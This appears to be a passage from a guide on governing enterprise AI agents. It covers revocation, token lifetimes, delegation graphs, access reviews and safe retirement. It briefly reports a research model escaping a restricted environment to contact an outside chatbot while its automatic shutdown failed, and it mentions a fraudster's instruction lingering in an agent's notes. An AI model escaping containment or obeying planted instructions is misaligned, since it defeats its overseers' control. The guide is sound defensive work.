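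| 5. Disable the agent | Blocks its account, certificate renewals and API keys | The issuer refuses a new token, and every old one has expired or fails |
| 6. Check similar agents | Holds agents with the same connector, template or model | Their logs show no activity of the same kind |

Confirmation that an agent's access has ended should come from the system the agent was using, because the identity provider may show the account as disabled while a payments system still accepts a token issued ten minutes earlier.

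If the agent's credential has been stolen, or nobody can tell which copy of the agent was responsible, the company should start with step 5 instead of following the steps in order, and then restore access gradually. It can also hold all of the agent's payments while it investigates.

If the agent runs on a temporary machine, someone should save its notes, logs and working files before the machine resets, because the reset can destroy the evidence of what the agent read.

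After the agent has stopped, the company has to repair what the agent changed and find out why the controls failed. OpenAI advises writing down in advance who responds and what has to happen before the agent can start again. It also recommends running drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data. Somebody should read the invoice agent's notes before it restarts, because they may still contain the fraudster's instruction or a reminder to finish the payment.

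### What a delay costs

An agent's speed makes the lifetime of its tokens important. If an agent makes *v* calls a second, its token lasts *L* seconds and the news of a revocation takes *d* seconds to arrive, the most calls it can still make are:

*v* × (*L* + *d*)

This is the budget that Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest for stale authority. Suppose an agent makes two calls a second, and the company stops issuing tokens to it immediately (*d* = 0):

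| Token lifetime | Calls before the last token expires |
|---|---|
| One hour | 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 |
| Five minutes | 2 × 300 = 600 |

These are worst cases, in which the agent received a new token just before revocation. If the company revokes at a random moment, the average is about half as many. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot renew its token. If the company forgets to block renewals, a five-minute token offers no protection, because the software will keep replacing it.

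Short token lifetimes matter less when a problem goes unnoticed for hours. An agent making two calls a second will have made 36,000 calls if it misbehaves for five hours before anyone acts. By the time its token expires, the total could reach 43,200 with a one-hour token or 36,600 with a five-minute token, a difference of 15%. Detecting the problem an hour sooner would prevent more calls than switching to the shorter token.

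How much harm an agent can do also depends on its limits, not just on how many calls it makes. The invoice agent can pay out at most $20,000 a day, whether it makes 600 calls or 7,200. An agent that reads customer records has no comparable limit unless the company sets one.

### Event-driven revocation

Many systems accept a token after checking only its signature and expiry time. This is fast, but they will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Checking each token with the authorisation server at every request makes revocation almost immediate, but the agent's work then stops whenever the server is unavailable.

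*Event-driven revocation* avoids most of these extra requests by sending a message when something changes. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, publishes a standard for such messages called the Shared Signals Framework. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. For the invoice agent, the process could work like this:

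1. The payments system subscribes to security events from the company's identity provider.
2. An analyst confirms that someone has compromised the agent, and the provider stops issuing tokens to it.
3. The provider sends the payments system a signed message that names the agent and reports that its session has been revoked.
4. The payments system checks the signature, finds the agent's open sessions and refuses further requests from them.

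An agent making two calls a second can make about 20 more calls if the revocation message takes ten seconds to arrive. If the message never arrives, the agent can continue until its token expires, so the company still needs short-lived tokens.

The two systems also have to agree on whom an event concerns. If an event names the clerk, the payments system might close her session but leave the agent's session in her name open. The company can test this with a harmless account before it relies on these events. It should also check that the outside services its agents use accept them, since many do not.

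### Withdrawing one delegation

A shared agent may have authority from several sources, and a company may want to withdraw the authority from only one of them. At the wholesale company, the helper agent reads scanned invoices for the invoice agent and translates documents for an agent in the sales department. If the company withdraws the invoice agent's delegation by revoking the helper and everything below it, the translations stop too.

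VERA has a rule for this. It treats delegations as arrows in a graph that begins with the people or systems whose authority everyone accepts. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it. If *G* is the graph and *e* is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that lose their authority are

*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

where reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some path leads to, and the backslash means "except those in". The helper stays in both sets because the path through the sales agent survives, so it is not in *T*. If the helper had passed work to an agent at an outside firm, that agent would keep its authority too, because the path through the sales agent also leads to it.

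The company has to apply the rule separately to each permission. The sales agent's delegation lets the helper read sales documents, but should not preserve the helper's access to invoices. If the company used one graph for all permissions, the helper could keep access to both.

Withdrawing several delegations at once requires calculating their effects together. If the company withdraws both delegations to the helper, a system that calculates each result separately and then combines them would revoke nothing, because each calculation still includes the other delegation. In about 21% of tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have been revoked.

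Liu and colleagues also tested the rule on 1,960 withdrawals of delegations in workflows run in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In 320 of these, a shared agent still had another valid delegation. VERA preserved the agent in all 320, whereas revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation always stopped it. Revoking only the agents inside one organisation gave the right result in 49% of all the withdrawals, and failed in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organisation.

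VERA's perfect score is unsurprising because its own rule defines the right answer. The more useful result is how often simpler methods give a different answer, although the workflows were controlled tests and may not resemble those of a real company. Applying the rule takes about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signatures that prove the result takes almost half a second, but this is done only when a revocation arrives, not at every call.

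VERA still needs something like shared signals to deliver the revocation. It also does not suit a permission that requires two people's approval, because one surviving delegation path would keep the permission active. If an attacker has taken over the helper, the company should revoke the helper completely, regardless of who else has delegated to it.

### Response times for people and agents

Three recent figures seem to show that companies can stop agents far faster than people, but they measure different things:

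| Figure | What it measures | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 67 days | Average time to contain an insider incident | Employees, contractors and thieves using their credentials |
| Five hours or more | Detection and response, according to 58% of survey respondents | Agents at the surveyed organisations |
| 35 seconds | Longest delay between an order to stop and the end of model output | OpenAI's own research jobs |

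The first comes from *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026), which covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations in 2025. The average containment time had fallen from 81 days the year before, but organisations contained only 13% of incidents within 30 days. More than half of the incidents involved careless staff rather than deliberate attacks. Containing them may mean tracing lost data or changing how a department works, which takes much longer than disabling an account. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study.

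The figure for agents comes from a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published in April. Zenity, an agent security vendor, commissioned it. The Cloud Security Alliance reports the 58% as a share of respondents, so it does not show that 58% of incidents took this long. Only 47% reported an agent incident in the past year. If both percentages refer to all respondents, some of the 58% must have been estimating or remembering an older case.

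OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a stopped job fails its permission check the next time it requests output from the model. The 35-second delay is an engineering limit caused by stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room itself fails, the model refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

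OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers research, internal use and release to customers separately, and the 35-second limit applies to research. The limit starts only once a person or monitoring system has decided to intervene, so it does not include the time taken to notice the problem. It also does not cover revoking tokens at outside services or repairing damage.

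An incident at OpenAI in September shows how much time these other stages can add. A research model found a way to contact an outside chatbot from a restricted environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Regular testing of the shutdown might have revealed the fault.

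A company should time its drills in stages: from the first harmful action to the alert, from the alert to a decision, and from the decision to the agent's last successful call. If the decision takes two hours because nobody knows who is allowed to stop the agent's payments, a faster shutdown won't help much.

### Access reviews and new work

Most changes to an agent's access are not responses to incidents. In an access review, a manager checks every few months whether each employee still needs their permissions. An agent's sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose, can review its permissions in the same way.

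The reviewer should see how often the agent used each permission, because someone given only a list of 60 permissions may quickly approve them all. The company can then remove unused permissions and restore them if needed. It could grant permissions that are necessary but rarely used, such as those for the annual accounts, for a week each year. If a sponsor does not respond to a review, the safest default is to let the agent's access expire after a warning.

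An agent needs a separate review when its work changes. When a clerk moves to purchasing, the personnel department records the new role, but an agent's job can change when someone adds a sentence to its instructions or connects another tool. OpenAI recommends a review whenever an agent gets new tools, more data, more autonomy or a different place to run. It also warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector. The company should block the new action until someone has approved it.

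The review should also cover risky combinations of old and new permissions, such as reading bank details and emailing outsiders.

If the new job is very different, a new agent is often better than an expanded one. Suppose the sales department wants the invoice agent to answer customers' questions. A separate agent would have its own baseline and would start without access to bank details or notes about suppliers. Maintaining two agents takes more work, but the company can retire either one without affecting the other.

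### When the sponsor leaves

If the head of accounts resigns, the invoice agent will keep working, but nobody will be accountable for it. The personnel department's leaving process should therefore list the agents she sponsors and any that use her account or act in her name.

The company can pass the sponsorship to her manager automatically, so that somebody can still disable the agent. However, the manager may know nothing about the agent and assume that the engineers are taking care of it. A deadline helps. For example, the company could give the manager 30 days to accept the agent, name another sponsor or retire it, and suspend the agent if the manager did none of these. It should warn the accounts department first, because suspending an agent that pays 400 invoices a day would cause trouble.

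When an employee leaves, the company must decide quickly what to do with any agents that act under her account. An agent that produces a weekly report will fail when the company disables that account, and somebody may be tempted to reopen it to get the report back. The company should give the agent its own service account with only the permissions it needs.

### Unused and disabled agents

An unused agent may go unnoticed, unlike an employee who stops coming to work. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* warns that many agents remain long after their intended use. In the same survey, which a security vendor paid for, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, according to BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds*.

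A company can search for agents that have done nothing for, say, 90 days. This would also find an agent that prepares the annual accounts, so the search should allow for each agent's expected schedule. An active agent is not necessarily useful, since a forgotten one may produce a report every morning that nobody opens. Only the agent's sponsor or the report's recipients can say whether it still has a purpose.

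Disabling an agent before deleting it is a good precaution, because somebody may turn out to depend on it. Disabling an account usually blocks sign-in but leaves its roles and group memberships attached, so the old permissions return when an administrator enables it again. This is convenient for a clerk who comes back from parental leave to the same job. But the old permissions may not suit an agent that returns after six months, because it may have a new model and a different task, and the company may have tightened its rules.

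The company should therefore save a list of the agent's permissions and remove them when it disables the account. If the company reactivates the agent, its sponsor can request the permissions it needs. A disabled account should also have a deletion date, or it will become a forgotten account that someone can restore with one click.

### The agent's memory and stored data

When an agent is retired, its memory stays in files and databases, whereas a clerk who leaves takes her memory with her and the company relies on her duty of confidentiality. The company can delete the agent's memory only if it knows where it is stored. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can remain after the agent loses access to its source. For example, a summary of suppliers' contracts stays readable after the agent has lost access to the contracts.

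The company has to decide separately about each kind of data:

| Data | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Payments and approvals | Keep them for as long as accounting law requires |
| Security logs | Keep them for the normal period, or longer during an investigation |
| Notes on suppliers | Review them, then pass on the useful facts |
| Prompts with staff's personal details | Delete them when the company no longer needs them |
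| Cached documents and search indexes | Delete them, including copies held by helper agents |
| Tokens and keys | Revoke them first, then delete them |

When an agent is replaced, a person should select which facts from its notes to pass on to the new agent, and check important ones, such as bank accounts, against the company's own records. Some notes will be useful, such as one recording that a haulage firm puts order numbers in its email subject lines. But if the old agent once copied a fraudster's instruction into its notes, the replacement could follow it. The notes may also contain information that the new agent has no permission to read.

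Deletion may take time to reach every copy. Backups often last for months, and a model provider may keep prompts for a period set in its contract. The company should record when these copies will expire and make sure restoring a backup does not also restore the agent. If the company used the agent's records to train another model, deleting the records will not remove what that model learned.

### Checking that retirement is complete

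An agent that has disappeared from the identity provider's list may still have a key or a scheduled job somewhere else. The registration record gives the company a starting point for a set of tests:

- **Try the old credentials.** A tester uses each token, certificate and API key in every system that accepted it. All of them should fail.
- **Send it some work.** A test invoice to the old mailbox should reach a person or the replacement agent, and the retired agent should not open it.
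- **Search for its name.** Scheduled jobs, delegations, shared channels, approval rules and proxy settings may still refer to it.
- **Search for its memory.** Before retirement, someone adds a unique phrase to the agent's notes. Afterwards, a search for the phrase should find only the copies that the company meant to keep.
- **Watch for activity.** The logs should show no successful actions under its identity for at least one full cycle of its work, including a month-end.

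A refused request during the last test is also useful evidence, because it may come from a copy of the agent on a forgotten server or from somebody who has found an old key.

After deleting the agent's account, the company should keep a short record of its identifier, its last sponsor and the date it stopped. It should not give the same name to a new agent. A forgotten rule in the payments system might still grant access to anything called "invoice-agent", and an investigator reading last year's logs could confuse the old agent with the new one.
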